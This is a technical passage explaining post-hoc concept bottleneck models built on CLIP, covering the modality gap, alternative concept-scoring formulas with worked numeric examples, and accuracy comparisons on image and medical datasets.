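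Moayeri and colleagues also report that CLIP's text encoder often ignores negations, and that some words in longer queries count far more than others. A vector for "no whiskers" may therefore point in much the same direction as one for "whiskers". It is safer to include "whiskers" and let the class predictor give it a negative weight. It is also safer to limit each concept to a single idea.

### The modality gap

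Although CLIP's training matches images with captions, it does not put them in the same place. Liang and colleagues embedded 5,000 photographs and their captions and found the two kinds of embedding in completely separate regions. They named this the modality gap and measured it as the difference between the two means:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i .$$

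The length of $\Delta$ was 0.82, which is large for embeddings that all have length 1.

The researchers trace the gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings to two causes. The first is that a neural network, even before training, maps its inputs into a narrow cone. Pairs of embeddings from an untrained ResNet had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. CLIP's two encoders start from different random weights, so their cones differ. The second cause is the contrastive loss, which keeps the cones apart at a low temperature. In models trained from scratch with ordinary initialization, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. When the researchers rotated the text embeddings before training to almost close the gap, it still grew from 0.04 to 0.75.

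*It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes the gap to contrastive training alone, because a gap remained in a simulation that eliminated the other proposed causes. A PCBM uses CLIP without retraining it, so the gap's cause matters less than whether the gap is the same for every image. Zhang, Sui and Yeung-Levy (2024) argue in *Connect, Collapse, Corrupt* that it nearly is. They found that, for captioned photographs, subtracting the caption's embedding from the image's embedding leaves approximately a constant vector plus random noise.

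CAVs avoid this problem because they are computed from image embeddings. A difference of means between two groups of image embeddings cancels any offset that all images share, and an SVM's boundary shifts with the images. A text vector, however, has to be compared with image embeddings that are offset from the text embeddings.

### How a bias term absorbs a constant gap

Suppose the gap is exactly constant, and write $f(x) = h(x) + \Delta$, where $h(x)$ is the image embedding with the gap removed. The dot product with the text vector $c_i$ of concept $i$ is

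$$f(x)^\top c_i = h(x)^\top c_i + \Delta^\top c_i .$$

The last term differs between concepts but is the same for every image. With $w_{ki}$ as the weight of concept $i$ for class $k$, and $b_k$ as the bias, the output for the class becomes

$$\sum_i w_{ki}\, f(x)^\top c_i + b_k = \sum_i w_{ki}\, h(x)^\top c_i + \Big(b_k + \sum_i w_{ki}\,\Delta^\top c_i\Big).$$

The gap changes only the bias. If, for example, the gap lowers every image's score for "stripes" by 0.3 and for "hooves" by 0.2, and their weights for "zebra" are 10 and 5, the zebra output drops by $3 + 1 = 4$ for every image. Raising the bias by 4 cancels this drop. PCBM penalizes the weights but not the bias, so the best weights and the resulting predictions are the same with and without the gap.

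### When the bias is not enough

This argument depends on fitting a bias to the scores, which zero-shot classification doesn't do. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, subtracted a fixed offset along the main gap direction from the image embeddings of three encoders on five datasets. As expected from the algebra, this was equivalent to adding a different constant to each class's score, and it changed 27% of predictions. Average accuracy fell only from 60.7% to 58.7%, because 5.8% of images went from wrong to right while 7.8% went from right to wrong.

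Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) found in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* that these constants bias predictions towards particular classes. When they moved image and class-name embeddings towards each other, each by half the gap, the classes whose text embeddings had the lowest dot product with the gap vector tended to collect the most predictions (average rank correlation 0.74 over ten datasets). These results also limit the claim by Zhang and colleagues that the gap is perpendicular to the differences between embeddings. If that held exactly, $\Delta^\top c$ would be equal for all texts and no ranking would change. In a PCBM, a higher raw score for "stripes" than for "dots" therefore does not show that an image is more striped than dotted.

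Editing a weight after training can also leave the class predictor with the wrong bias. If a user sets the weight of "hooves" to zero in the example above, the gap no longer lowers the zebra output through that concept, but the bias still compensates for it, so the zebra output is 1 too high for every image. Subtracting each concept's average training score before fitting the class predictor prevents this.

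Rescaling is another exception. If a builder removes part of each embedding and then restores its length to 1, every image's embedding is divided by a different number, and no constant can undo that. In Sharma and Saxena's experiments, removing the gap direction from the embeddings lowered zero-shot accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, and removing it and then rescaling lowered accuracy by 9.1 points. Rescaling can also help. When they subtracted the full image mean from the images and the full text mean from the texts, and then rescaled, accuracy rose by 2.5 points.

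The gap may not be constant. According to *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026), shifting the embeddings to align their means leaves images and captions easy to tell apart and makes matching them less accurate. *COMET* (2026), which studies models of sound and text, reports that what remains after subtracting the constant has meaningful structure, whereas Zhang and colleagues assumed it was random noise. Any part of the gap that varies from image to image changes the concept scores in ways that a bias can't correct. A bias also can't correct for a change of image type after training, because it fits the average offset of the training images.

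Tuning the text vectors is a more thorough remedy, but they can lose some of their meaning. Ozdemir and colleagues start from the text embeddings of their concepts and adjust them so that classification through the concepts reproduces CLIP's own predictions, with a penalty for moving away from the original embeddings. They train no separate class predictor. On the classes used for tuning, from a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy was 37.7% when the penalty kept the vectors very close to the text embeddings, compared with 70.6% for CLIP itself. A weaker penalty gave 69.9%. With a much weaker penalty still, accuracy matched CLIP's, but concepts unrelated to the image began to appear in the explanations.

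### Backbones other than CLIP

The text vectors exist only in CLIP's embedding space, so they don't work directly with other backbones, such as those of the bird and skin models. Moayeri and colleagues connect another backbone's space to CLIP's with a linear map, in four steps:

1. Run the ImageNet training images through both the backbone $f$ and CLIP's image encoder $f_{\text{CLIP}}$. This step needs no labels.
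2. Find the matrix $W$ and offset $a$ that minimise the average of $\lVert W^\top f(x) + a - f_{\text{CLIP}}(x)\rVert_2^2$.
3. Map the backbone's embedding of each new image into CLIP's space with $W$ and $a$.
4. Compare the result with the text embeddings of the concepts.

In a test with three source networks and a target other than CLIP, about a fifth of the ImageNet images were enough to fit the map. The researchers also tried mapping the text vectors into the backbone's space, but this worked less well. They suspect that CLIP's space has too few dimensions to predict most backbones' embeddings well.

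If dot products serve as scores, the map yields ordinary concept vectors for the original backbone:

$$\big(W^\top f(x) + a\big)^\top c_i = f(x)^\top (W c_i) + a^\top c_i .$$

The vector $W c_i$ can go directly into the concept bank, and the class predictor's bias absorbs the constant $a^\top c_i$. The equivalence is only approximate for Moayeri and colleagues' scores, because they use cosine similarity, which also divides by the length of the mapped embedding.

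The tests covered a range of networks trained only on ImageNet, most of them much smaller than the CLIP model. With class names as the concepts, self-supervised vision transformers reached 85% accuracy on 17 broad categories of ImageNet images. Most of the networks recognised plain colour patches better than CLIP did. But text can only retrieve what the backbone represents, and most of the networks did barely better than chance on handwritten and photographed digits, presumably because telling digits apart is of little use for ImageNet.

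One concept bottleneck used a ResNet-50 and RIVAL10, a set of ImageNet photographs in ten classes with 28 labeled attributes. Its attribute vectors came from text, and the attribute labels were used only to check the scores. The average AUROC was 0.8, meaning that an image with the attribute scored higher than one without it about 80% of the time. Scores were most reliable for parts of objects, some of them almost perfect, and least reliable for colours. A linear classifier trained on these scores predicted the class with 93.8% accuracy, compared with 94.5% for one trained on the true attribute labels.

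The difference is suspiciously small, given how much less reliable the scores are than the labels. The scores probably carry information about the class beyond the attributes they are named after. The fitting method makes this likely, because least squares uses anything in the backbone's embedding that helps to predict CLIP's. A backbone that discards colour but recognises strawberries can still produce a high score for "red". In one example, the bottleneck mistook a truck for a ship, and the concept that contributed most to the "ship" prediction was "blue". Moayeri and colleagues point to the blue sky behind the truck.

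The map's training goal also matters. Training it to classify ImageNet images correctly, instead of reproducing CLIP's embeddings, raised accuracy by about 5% on tasks similar to ImageNet but lowered it by about 11% on unrelated ones, such as textures and hair colour. A map trained only to separate the ImageNet classes can discard other information, including concepts.

Researchers still use such maps. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses one to describe the features behind a classifier's decision in words, and *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) fits maps in both directions. *CLIP Free Label Free Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) proposes a way to convert a frozen classifier into a concept bottleneck model without CLIP or concept labels.

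### Medical and other specialised concepts

Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that CLIP was good at everyday concepts such as "red" and "thorns" but less reliable for specialised ones such as "blue whitish veils". They judged the biomedical image-text models available at the time less competitive because of their smaller training sets.

Results from Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that the problem lies more in the text vectors than in CLIP's image embeddings. On three medical datasets, they compared a linear probe on CLIP with LaBo, an earlier concept bottleneck that uses CLIP text vectors. The LaBo results cover banks of 10 to 50 concepts per class under standard training.

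| Dataset | Linear probe | LaBo | AdaCBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 80.9% | 73.0–74.9% | 81.9–82.8% |
| BCCD (blood cells) | 74.5% | 54.5–57.6% | 73.8–74.3% |
| DR (retina photographs) | 78.0% | 74.6–75.8% | 78.2–78.3% |

The linear probe shows that the image embeddings contain the information needed to classify the images, but LaBo recovers less of it through text concepts. Part of the shortfall comes from slow training, since LaBo reached 80.3% accuracy on skin lesions with 50 concepts per class after 10,000 passes through the data. It still reached only 69.2% on blood cells.

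AdaCBM closes the gap in accuracy with an adapter, a small trainable network between CLIP's image encoder and the concept scores. But the adapter can make the scores harder to interpret. It learns only from the diagnoses, so training can change what the score for a "blue" or "irregular" feature measures if that improves the predictions. This can't happen in PCBM, because its embeddings and concept vectors are fixed.

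The concepts came from GPT-4, which described the colour, shape, size and texture of each disease. A senior doctor independently wrote 40 concepts for each task, and their average cosine similarity to the generated ones was between 0.66 and 0.72. This suggests that a language model can supply roughly the right vocabulary, but it doesn't show that CLIP can find those features in an image. The selection step doesn't test that either, because it gives priority to concepts whose scores best separate one disease from the rest, and a concept's scores can do that without measuring the feature it names.

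An image-text model trained on medical material addresses the problem more directly. MONET (*Nature Medicine*, 2024) learned from dermatology images paired with text from the medical literature, so its text encoder has seen many terms that are rare in web captions. A modality gap is still likely, since Liang and colleagues also found one in a medical image-text model. For a bank of eight skin signs, it would be sensible to test the text vectors on the labeled Derm7pt images before relying on them, and to use those images to fit CAVs for any signs whose text vectors fail.

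## How are image embeddings turned into concept scores?

A concept bank is a set of directions in embedding space, derived from labeled images or text. To classify an image, the model first uses these directions to convert the image's embedding into one score per concept. Different formulas for this step can rank two concepts differently for the same image, or give the same concept scores with opposite signs. Some of these differences disappear once the class predictor trains on the scores, but others change which concepts appear in the explanation.

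### Four scores for one image

If an embedding is $f = (3, 4)$ and two concept vectors are $c_1 = (2, 0)$ and $c_2 = (1, 1)$, the dot products are $f \cdot c_1 = 6$ and $f \cdot c_2 = 7$. The lengths are $\lVert f\rVert = 5$, $\lVert c_1\rVert = 2$ and $\lVert c_2\rVert = \sqrt2$.

| Score | Formula | $c_1$ | $c_2$ | If $f$ doubles | If a concept vector doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBM coefficient | $f\cdot c\,/\,\lVert c\rVert^2$ | 1.5 | 3.5 | Doubles | Its score halves |
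| Signed length | $f\cdot c\,/\,\lVert c\rVert$ | 3 | 4.95 | Doubles | No change |
| Cosine | $f\cdot c\,/\,(\lVert f\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert)$ | 0.6 | 0.99 | No change | No change |
| Joint coordinates | $(CC^\top)^{-1}Cf$ | −0.5 | 4 | Doubles | Its score halves |

The first row is the formula Yuksekgonul and colleagues give for PCBM. It gives $c_1$ a score of 1.5 because the point closest to $f$ on the line through the origin along $c_1$ is $(3, 0)$, which is 1.5 times $c_1$. The signed length is the distance from the origin to that point, with a minus sign if the point is on the opposite side of the origin from $c_1$. The cosine depends only on the angle between $f$ and the concept vector, which is 53 degrees for $c_1$ and 8 degrees for $c_2$.

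Joint coordinates are the coefficients, chosen together for the whole bank, that bring the weighted sum of the concept vectors as close as possible to $f$. Here the coordinates are $-0.5$ and $4$, and the sum equals $f$ exactly, because $-0.5\,(2,0) + 4\,(1,1) = (3,4)$.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe their scoring step as a projection onto the subspace that the concept vectors span. That description fits the joint coordinates better than their formula, which projects onto each concept vector separately. Adding the separate projections gives $1.5\,(2,0) + 3.5\,(1,1) = (6.5, 3.5)$, which is too large in the first entry because $c_1$ and $c_2$ both contribute to it. The two methods agree only if the concept vectors are all perpendicular, and concept vectors learned from ordinary photographs often aren't.

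The instructions with Yuksekgonul and colleagues' code cover how to build a concept bank and train the models but don't include the scoring formula, so anyone comparing weights with theirs should check the scoring function itself. Schmalwasser and colleagues' reimplementation follows PCBM in making the concept layer a linear map with no offset.

### Distance to an SVM boundary

A concept vector learned with an SVM comes with an intercept $b$, which sets the position of the boundary. Adding the intercept to the signed length gives the distance from the embedding to that boundary:

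$$\frac{f\cdot c + b}{\lVert c\rVert}.$$

Suppose $c_1$ has an intercept of −8. Its boundary is then where the first entry equals 4, and the example image's signed distance from it is $(6-8)/2 = -1$. The SVM would classify the concept as absent, although the PCBM coefficient is 1.5. Because the coefficient omits the intercept, a positive score does not mean that the concept is present.

The *torch_concepts.nn.CAVEmbeddingToConcept* component of PyTorch Concepts, a software library for concept models, computes concept scores by fitting a logistic regression for each concept. It divides both the weights and the intercept by the length of the weight vector, so the weights have length 1 and the sign of the score always matches the classifier's prediction.

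The intercept does not affect the final predictions, because the class predictor's bias can absorb it, just as it absorbs a constant modality gap. The intercept does help a person interpret the scores, because it makes a score of zero meaningful.

### Why one score turns negative

In the example, $c_1$ has a PCBM coefficient of 1.5 and a joint coordinate of −0.5. Only $c_2$ can contribute to the second entry of $f$, which is 4, so the sum must include four copies of $c_2$. These also add 4 to the first entry, which is only 3 in $f$, so we subtract half a copy of $c_1$, which makes its joint coordinate negative.

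A formula similar to PCBM's gives the same number. Subtracting from $c_1$ its projection onto $c_2$ leaves $(2,0) - (1,1) = (1,-1)$, and the coefficient of $f$ along this remainder is $(3 - 4)/2 = -0.5$. A joint coordinate therefore measures what a concept adds beyond all the others in the bank.

Suppose $c_1$ stands for "snow" and $c_2$ for "mountain", and that the mountain photographs used for $c_2$ were mostly snowy, so the mountain vector contains some snow. The PCBM coefficient for snow is positive because the image has a clear snow signal. The joint coordinate is −0.5 because the image has less snow than we would expect from its mountain signal, not because it has no snow.

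*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) compares concept bottlenecks with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a large set of directions and rebuild each embedding from a few of them. In its framework the coefficients can't be negative, so the embeddings that a bank can rebuild form a cone between its vectors. The vector $c_1$ lies at 0 degrees, $c_2$ at 45 and $f$ at 53, so $f$ is just outside the cone. The closest fit within the cone gives "snow" a score of 0 and "mountain" 3.5. The paper includes PCBM among the methods that its framework covers, but PCBM's scores are linear and can be negative.

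One practical drawback of joint coordinates is that each score depends on the other concepts in the bank. Adding a concept such as "ski slope" would change the coordinate for "snow" in every image, whereas the PCBM coefficient would stay at 1.5.

Joint coordinates also become unstable when two concept vectors are nearly parallel. If $c_1$ were $(1, 1.1)$, which is almost the same direction as $c_2$, the joint coordinates of $f$ would be 10 for $c_1$ and −7 for $c_2$. Raising the second entry of $f$ from 4 to 4.1 would change them to 11 and −8, but would raise the PCBM coefficients by only about 0.05 each. Two near-synonyms in a text bank could easily cause this instability. If the bank has more concepts than the embedding has dimensions, $CC^\top$ has no inverse, and infinitely many sets of coordinates fit equally well.

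### The whole model as one linear function

PCBM's scores are linear in the embedding, and its class predictor is linear in the scores. The complete model after the backbone is therefore linear too. With $w_{ki}$ as the weight of concept $i$ for class $k$, the output for the class is

$$\sum_i w_{ki}\,\frac{f\cdot c_i}{\lVert c_i\rVert^2} + b_k \;=\; v_k\cdot f + b_k, \qquad v_k = \sum_i \frac{w_{ki}}{\lVert c_i\rVert^2}\,c_i .$$

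The effective weight vector of the class, $v_k$, is a weighted sum of concept vectors. Suppose a class has a weight of 2 on $c_1$ and 1 on $c_2$. Leaving out the bias, its output from the scores is $2 \times 1.5 + 1 \times 3.5 = 6.5$. Its effective weight vector is $2\,(0.5, 0) + (0.5, 0.5) = (1.5, 0.5)$, whose dot product with $f$ is also 6.5.

A PCBM is a linear probe whose weight vectors must be weighted sums of concept vectors. Any part of an embedding perpendicular to every concept vector can't affect the prediction. The bird model's 112 concept vectors span at most 112 of the 512 dimensions in a ResNet18 embedding.

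When the bank spans all the directions in which embeddings vary, the restriction disappears. In the two-number example, weights of −2 and 2 give $-2 \times 1.5 + 2 \times 3.5 = 4$, which is simply the second entry of $f$. Any other linear probe is within reach too. Schmalwasser and colleagues write out the general solution. If the embeddings lie in an $m$-dimensional subspace with orthonormal basis $U$, and a classifier on the embeddings has weights $W_g$, then applying the class weights

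$$W_g\,U\,(CU)^{+}$$

to the dot products $Cf$ gives exactly the outputs of that classifier. The symbol $^{+}$ stands for the pseudoinverse, which undoes the multiplication by $CU$ provided that $CU$ has rank $m$. They derive this for random vectors, and the names of the concepts play no part in it. Only the penalty on the class weights then stands in the way of copying the probe.

Linearity also means that one model can have two different explanations. If the concept vectors are independent, a predictor on joint coordinates can reproduce any predictor on PCBM coefficients. The class with weights 2 and 1 on the PCBM coefficients needs weights 3 and 2 on the joint coordinates, and its output is again $3 \times (-0.5) + 2 \times 4 = 6.5$. "Snow" contributes $+3$ to the output when the model uses PCBM coefficients and $-1.5$ when it uses joint coordinates. Both are correct accounts of the same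 calculation, because the two scores measure different things about snow.

### How vector length decides which concepts survive

Doubling a concept vector halves its PCBM coefficient, but doubling the corresponding class weight exactly compensates. Without a penalty on the weights, the length of a concept vector therefore doesn't affect predictions. With PCBM's elastic-net penalty it can, because longer vectors need larger weights to give the same predictions, and the penalty grows with the size of the weights.

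Making $c_1$ ten times longer lowers its score from 1.5 to 0.15, so the class in the example needs a weight of 20 on $c_1$ to produce the same output. The absolute weights then add up to 21 instead of 3. Because of the larger penalty, the best solution may drop $c_1$ and rely on $c_2$, although neither concept's direction has changed.

The exact condition for a concept to stay out of the model shows the same thing. With cross-entropy loss, a weight that starts at zero stays there if

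$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[(p_k - y_k)\,s_i\big]\,\Big| \;\le\; \frac{\lambda\alpha}{N_c K},$$

where $s_i$ is the concept's score, $p_k$ is the predicted probability of the class and $y_k$ is 1 for images of that class and 0 for others. Scores ten times larger make the left side ten times larger, so the concept gets in more easily. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, because the fitted bias makes $p_k - y_k$ average to zero. What counts is how far the scores spread around their mean.

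The length of an SVM vector $c$ determines the margin, which extends $1/\lVert c\rVert$ on each side of the boundary. The PCBM coefficient therefore equals the signed length of the projection multiplied by half the margin's width. Concepts with a wide margin get larger scores and are penalized less. This preference is desirable if the margin is wide because the backbone separates the concept clearly, but the width may also come from the SVM's constant $C$.

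If $C$ is so small that every training image lies inside the margin, the concept vector's length is proportional to $C$. Lowering $C$ from 0.01 to 0.001 then makes every PCBM coefficient ten times larger, which has the same effect on the L1 part of the penalty as making $\lambda$ ten times smaller. Someone who tunes $C$ and $\lambda$ separately could easily mistake the effect of one for that of the other. The signed length avoids this problem because the concept vector's length cancels out.

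### Dividing by the length of the embedding

Class weights cannot compensate for dividing by $\lVert f\rVert$, because this number varies from image to image. The images $(3,4)$ and $(6,8)$ both have cosines of 0.6 and 0.99 with the two concepts, so any predictor that uses only cosines must give them the same output. A predictor that uses PCBM coefficients can distinguish them, for example with a threshold of 2 on the score for $c_1$, which is 1.5 for the first image and 3 for the second.

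Written out, the output for a class based on cosines is

$$\frac{v_k\cdot f}{\lVert f\rVert} + b_k .$$

The bias now counts for more relative to $v_k\cdot f$ when the embedding is long. If all the biases were zero, dividing would not change the predicted class for a given set of weights, but it would change the predicted probabilities and therefore the weights learned in training.

Whether dividing by an embedding's length helps depends on whether that length carries information about the image. This matters little for CLIP, because its training compares embeddings only after scaling them to length 1. Scaling both the image embeddings and the text vectors this way makes the PCBM coefficient, the signed length and the cosine all equal to the dot product, but the joint coordinates still differ.

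### Why CLIP's cosines lie close together

CLIP's cosines could in principle range from −1 to 1, but for any one concept they usually differ little between images. The training loss is one reason. With a temperature of 1/100, a small lead is enough. If the right caption's cosine is 0.15 higher than that of every other caption in a batch of 32,768, the size used in CLIP's training, its probability is

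$$\frac{1}{1 + 32{,}767\,e^{-15}} \approx 0.99 .$$

Beyond that point the loss has almost nothing to gain from pushing the cosines further apart.

The shape of the embedding space also narrows the range of scores. Image embeddings occupy a narrow cone, so they share a large common component, which adds the same amount to a concept's score in every image. Suppose the average image embedding has a length of 0.8 (an invented figure). Since every embedding has length 1, the total variance around the average is $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. If this variance were spread evenly over the 1,024 dimensions of a CLIP ResNet-50 embedding, the scores for a single concept would have a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{0.36/1024} \approx 0.02$. Real embeddings vary more in some directions than in others, so some concepts have a wider range of scores than this and others a narrower one. The modality gap shifts each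 concept's range up or down.

Concepts whose scores fall in a narrow band need large class weights. If the scores for "stripes" run from 0.18 to 0.24, moving the output by 3 across that range takes a weight of 50. A concept whose scores run from 0.15 to 0.30 needs a weight of only 20 for the same effect, so its penalty is less than half as large. Small differences between scores also produce small gradients, which slow training. Chowdhury and colleagues attribute the slow training of LaBo, a CLIP-based bottleneck, to the fact that it trains only the weights and biases after the concept scores. The narrow range of those scores probably contributes too.

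The band also distorts explanations of single images. Chowdhury and colleagues, for instance, measure a concept's contribution to a prediction as its weight times its score. Consider these invented figures for a photograph of a zebra:

| Concept | Score | Average score | Weight | Weight × score | Weight × (score − average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0.24 | 0.20 | 50 | 12 | 2 |
| Animal | 0.25 | 0.25 | 60 | 15 | 0 |

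"Animal" contributes most to the prediction when measured by the raw product of weight and score, even though this image scores no higher on "animal" than the average image. Subtracting each concept's average score moves the constant part of its contribution into the bias. The prediction stays the same, but "stripes" now contributes most.

### Putting the concepts on a common scale

The usual remedy is to standardize each concept's scores by subtracting their mean $\mu_i$ over the training images and dividing by their standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The scores for all concepts then have the same spread, and a class weight $w_{ki}$ is the change in the class's output when the concept's score rises by one standard deviation. The model is still linear in the embedding, with $w_{ki}/\sigma_i$ in place of $w_{ki}$.

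Min-max scaling maps the lowest training score to 0 and the highest to 1. Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026), in *CHOQOLATE*, apply it to CLIP's dot products because their class predictor needs it. Instead of a weighted sum, they use a Choquet integral, which also takes account of pairs of concepts:

$$\sum_j a_j u_j + \sum_{j<l}\big(b_{jl}\min(u_j,u_l) + c_{jl}\max(u_j,u_l)\big).$$

Here $u_j$ is the scaled score of concept $j$, and the nonnegative weights $a_j$, $b_{jl}$ and $c_{jl}$ add up to 1. The minimum is high only when both concepts score high, and the maximum is high when at least one does. These terms could be useless on raw cosines. For example, if "stripes" ranges from 0.18 to 0.24 and "animal" from 0.25 to 0.35, the minimum is always the score for "stripes" and the maximum is always the score for "animal".

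After min-max scaling or standardization, a concept score is only relative to the other images in the dataset. In a dataset of plain cars, the car that looks slightly more striped than the rest gets a 1 for "stripes" after min-max scaling. Min-max scaling also depends entirely on the lowest and highest scores, so one outlier can squeeze the other scores together, and later images can fall outside 0 to 1. Standardization is less sensitive to single images, but it gives a score that is mostly noise the same spread as a reliable one.

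Rescaling concepts one at a time also doesn't change the correlations between them. Kazmierczak and colleagues found that CLIP's scores for "hair", "muzzle" and "tail" are correlated across photographs of cats, dogs and cars, and that the "tail" score is high even when only the animal's face is visible. They don't try to remove these correlations, and use the first of two layers of Choquet integrals to merge such concepts into a few groups.

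Schmalwasser and colleagues describe a variant of the cosine from Label-free CBM, a related method. It standardizes the entries of the two vectors, cubes each entry and then takes the cosine. An entry four times as large as another becomes 64 times as large, so a few strong matches dominate the score. The score is no longer linear in the embedding.

### Learning the scale, or moving the image

AdaCBM, the medical model by Chowdhury and colleagues, learns a scale and a shift for each concept along with the rest of the model. They arrive at this by looking at the scores geometrically. An image embedding scaled to length 1 is a point on a sphere. Each text vector defines a flat boundary through the sphere's centre, and the cosine is the point's signed distance from that boundary. In their notation, with $\hat{x}$ and $\hat{t}_j$ as the image and text embeddings at length 1, the output for class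 $i$ is

$$z_i = \sum_j V_{ji}\,\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert t_j\rVert\,\big(\hat{x}\cdot\hat{t}_j + \alpha_j\big) + \beta_i .$$

Training an ordinary class predictor can only rescale the distances, through $V_{ji}$, and shift them, through $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_i$. It doesn't move the points or the boundaries, which are set by CLIP. If CLIP places two diseases on the same side of every boundary at similar distances, rescaling won't separate them well.

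Chowdhury and colleagues therefore use their adapter to move the points, replacing $x$ with $F(x)$. They found that a two-layer adapter worked best for skin lesions and a one-layer adapter for blood cells and retina photographs. Placing the adapter after the text encoder, which moves the boundaries instead, gave lower accuracy. They attribute this to the datasets' lack of text, which the model would need to learn better text embeddings.

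They also fix in advance which concepts may contribute to which class, so a melanoma prediction can't use a concept chosen for another disease. The adapter makes the mapping from embedding to score nonlinear, so a class no longer has a single effective weight vector for all images.

### Scoring by sparse decomposition

*Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) uses the idea behind joint coordinates but limits how many concepts can contribute. Its method, PCBM-ReD, reconstructs each CLIP image embedding as a weighted sum of text embeddings and uses the weights as concept scores.

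The weights come from orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds one concept at a time:

1. Find the concept vector that points most nearly along the part of the embedding not yet explained, in either direction.
2. Refit the weights of all the concepts chosen so far, so that their sum comes as close as possible to the embedding.
3. Subtract this sum from the embedding and repeat with the remainder, until the allowed number of concepts is reached.

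For $f = (3,4)$, the procedure first picks $c_2$, whose cosine with $f$ is 0.99. Its best weight is 3.5, which leaves a remainder of $(-0.5, 0.5)$. If the procedure stops here, the scores are 0 for $c_1$ and 3.5 for $c_2$. If it continues, it adds $c_1$ and refits both weights, which gives the joint coordinates, −0.5 and 4. Allowing more concepts therefore moves the scores from a single PCBM coefficient towards the full joint solution.

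To choose the concept vocabulary, Gong and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings of the task's own images. For each direction it finds, they take the 20 images with the strongest response, have a vision-language model describe them, and ask a language model to propose concepts that the descriptions share. The language model then rates each proposal from 1 to 10 for relevance, visibility and freedom from shortcuts such as the background, and they keep only those rated above 6.

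A greedy algorithm picks from this pool the concepts whose text embeddings together best reconstruct a sample of training images. At each step it computes the part of a candidate's vector that lies outside the span of the vectors already chosen, and it discards the candidate if that part is zero. This keeps the chosen vectors linearly independent, but two of them can still be nearly parallel.

After the decomposition, Gong and colleagues discard the remainder and train a linear layer with weights $W$ on the rebuilt embedding. The class weights for concept $j$ are then $W^\top c_j$. PCBM-ReD makes the scores sparse, so in principle each image uses few concepts, whereas PCBM makes the class weights sparse, so each class uses few concepts.

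In practice the scores are not very sparse. The search for the number of nonzero weights starts at 650, while embeddings from the main CLIP model have 768 numbers and so allow at most 768 independent concepts. With so many terms, the rebuilt embedding is nearly the same as the original. When images are classified by class name with no training on the task, the rebuilt embeddings give an accuracy within 0.3 percentage points of CLIP's own on each of 11 datasets. The published explanations list the top three concepts for an image, but several hundred others also contribute to the sum.

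Gong and colleagues report significantly higher accuracy with these decomposition weights than with plain CLIP similarities, averaged over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the CUB birds. When every concept in a linearly independent bank is used, the similarities and the weights are linear functions of each other, so an unrestricted linear predictor could make the same predictions from either. Extra information can therefore hardly explain the higher accuracy, which more likely comes from training. Their linear layer works on the embedding itself and starts from the text embeddings of the class names, which already classify fairly well, whereas a predictor on raw similarities has to learn large weights for scores that barely vary. The comparison supports decomposition as a way to train an accurate model, but it doesn't show whether the scores describe the images better.

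### Choosing a score for a bank

For vectors learned with an SVM, the distance to the boundary is the most useful score. A score of zero means the embedding lies on the boundary, and vector length doesn't affect the penalty. The PCBM coefficient is adequate if the builder first scales all the concept vectors to length 1, which makes it equal to the signed length.

CLIP text vectors have no decision boundary, so their scores can only be relative. Cosine similarity is the natural score because CLIP was trained to compare embeddings that way, and standardizing the scores on the training images makes the class weights comparable. Standardization matters even more for a mixed bank, such as one that uses text vectors for some skin signs and SVM vectors for the rest. Text vectors have length 1, but the length of SVM vectors depends on $C$, so with unscaled PCBM coefficients the penalty could favour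 a concept merely because of the method used to obtain its vector.

Joint coordinates suit a small bank of clearly distinct concepts when the goal is to measure what each concept adds to the others. The eight skin signs would qualify, provided that the vectors for pairs such as regular and irregular streaks are not too close to parallel. If the bank has thousands of text concepts, more than the embedding has dimensions, sparse decomposition still gives an answer but joint coordinates don't. A cap of ten or twenty concepts per image would keep that answer short enough to read, though the weighted sum of concepts would match the embedding less closely.

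## How accurate are these models, and what does accuracy show?

A class predictor that uses only concept scores loses any information in the embedding that the concept vectors don't capture, so a bottleneck can reduce accuracy. In 2022, Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured this loss on six datasets. Newer methods have almost eliminated it. But predictors that use random vectors are nearly as accurate as those that use meaningful ones, so accuracy is weak evidence about the concepts.

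### PCBM against the original model

| Dataset | Backbone | Concepts | Metric | Original model | PCBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP ResNet50 | 170 | Accuracy | 0.888 | 0.777 |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP ResNet50 | 170 | Accuracy | 0.701 | 0.520 |
| COCO-Stuff | CLIP ResNet50 | 170 | mAP | 0.770 | 0.741 |
| CUB birds | ResNet18 | 112 | Accuracy | 0.612 | 0.588 |
| HAM10000 skin lesions | Inception | 8 | AUROC | 0.963 | 0.947 |
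| ISIC skin lesions | Inception | 8 | AUROC | 0.821 | 0.736 |

The PCBM figures are averages over ten random seeds, with standard errors of at most 0.012. The "original model" is a linear probe on the same backbone for CIFAR, COCO-Stuff and ISIC. For the bird dataset and HAM10000, it is the full trained network with its own classification layer.

AUROC is the probability that a malignant lesion gets a higher output than a benign one, so guessing gives 0.5. A COCO-Stuff image can contain several of the 20 object classes, so the researchers treated each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Average precision is high when the model ranks images that contain an object above those that don't, and mAP is its mean over the 20 classes.

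Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe PCBM as comparable to the original model on every dataset except CIFAR-100. The table supports this for COCO-Stuff, CUB and HAM10000, where PCBM scores less than 0.03 below the original. But on CIFAR-10 the error rate doubles, from 11.2% to 22.3%. They also write that PCBM matches the original on ISIC, but its lead over guessing there is about a quarter smaller.

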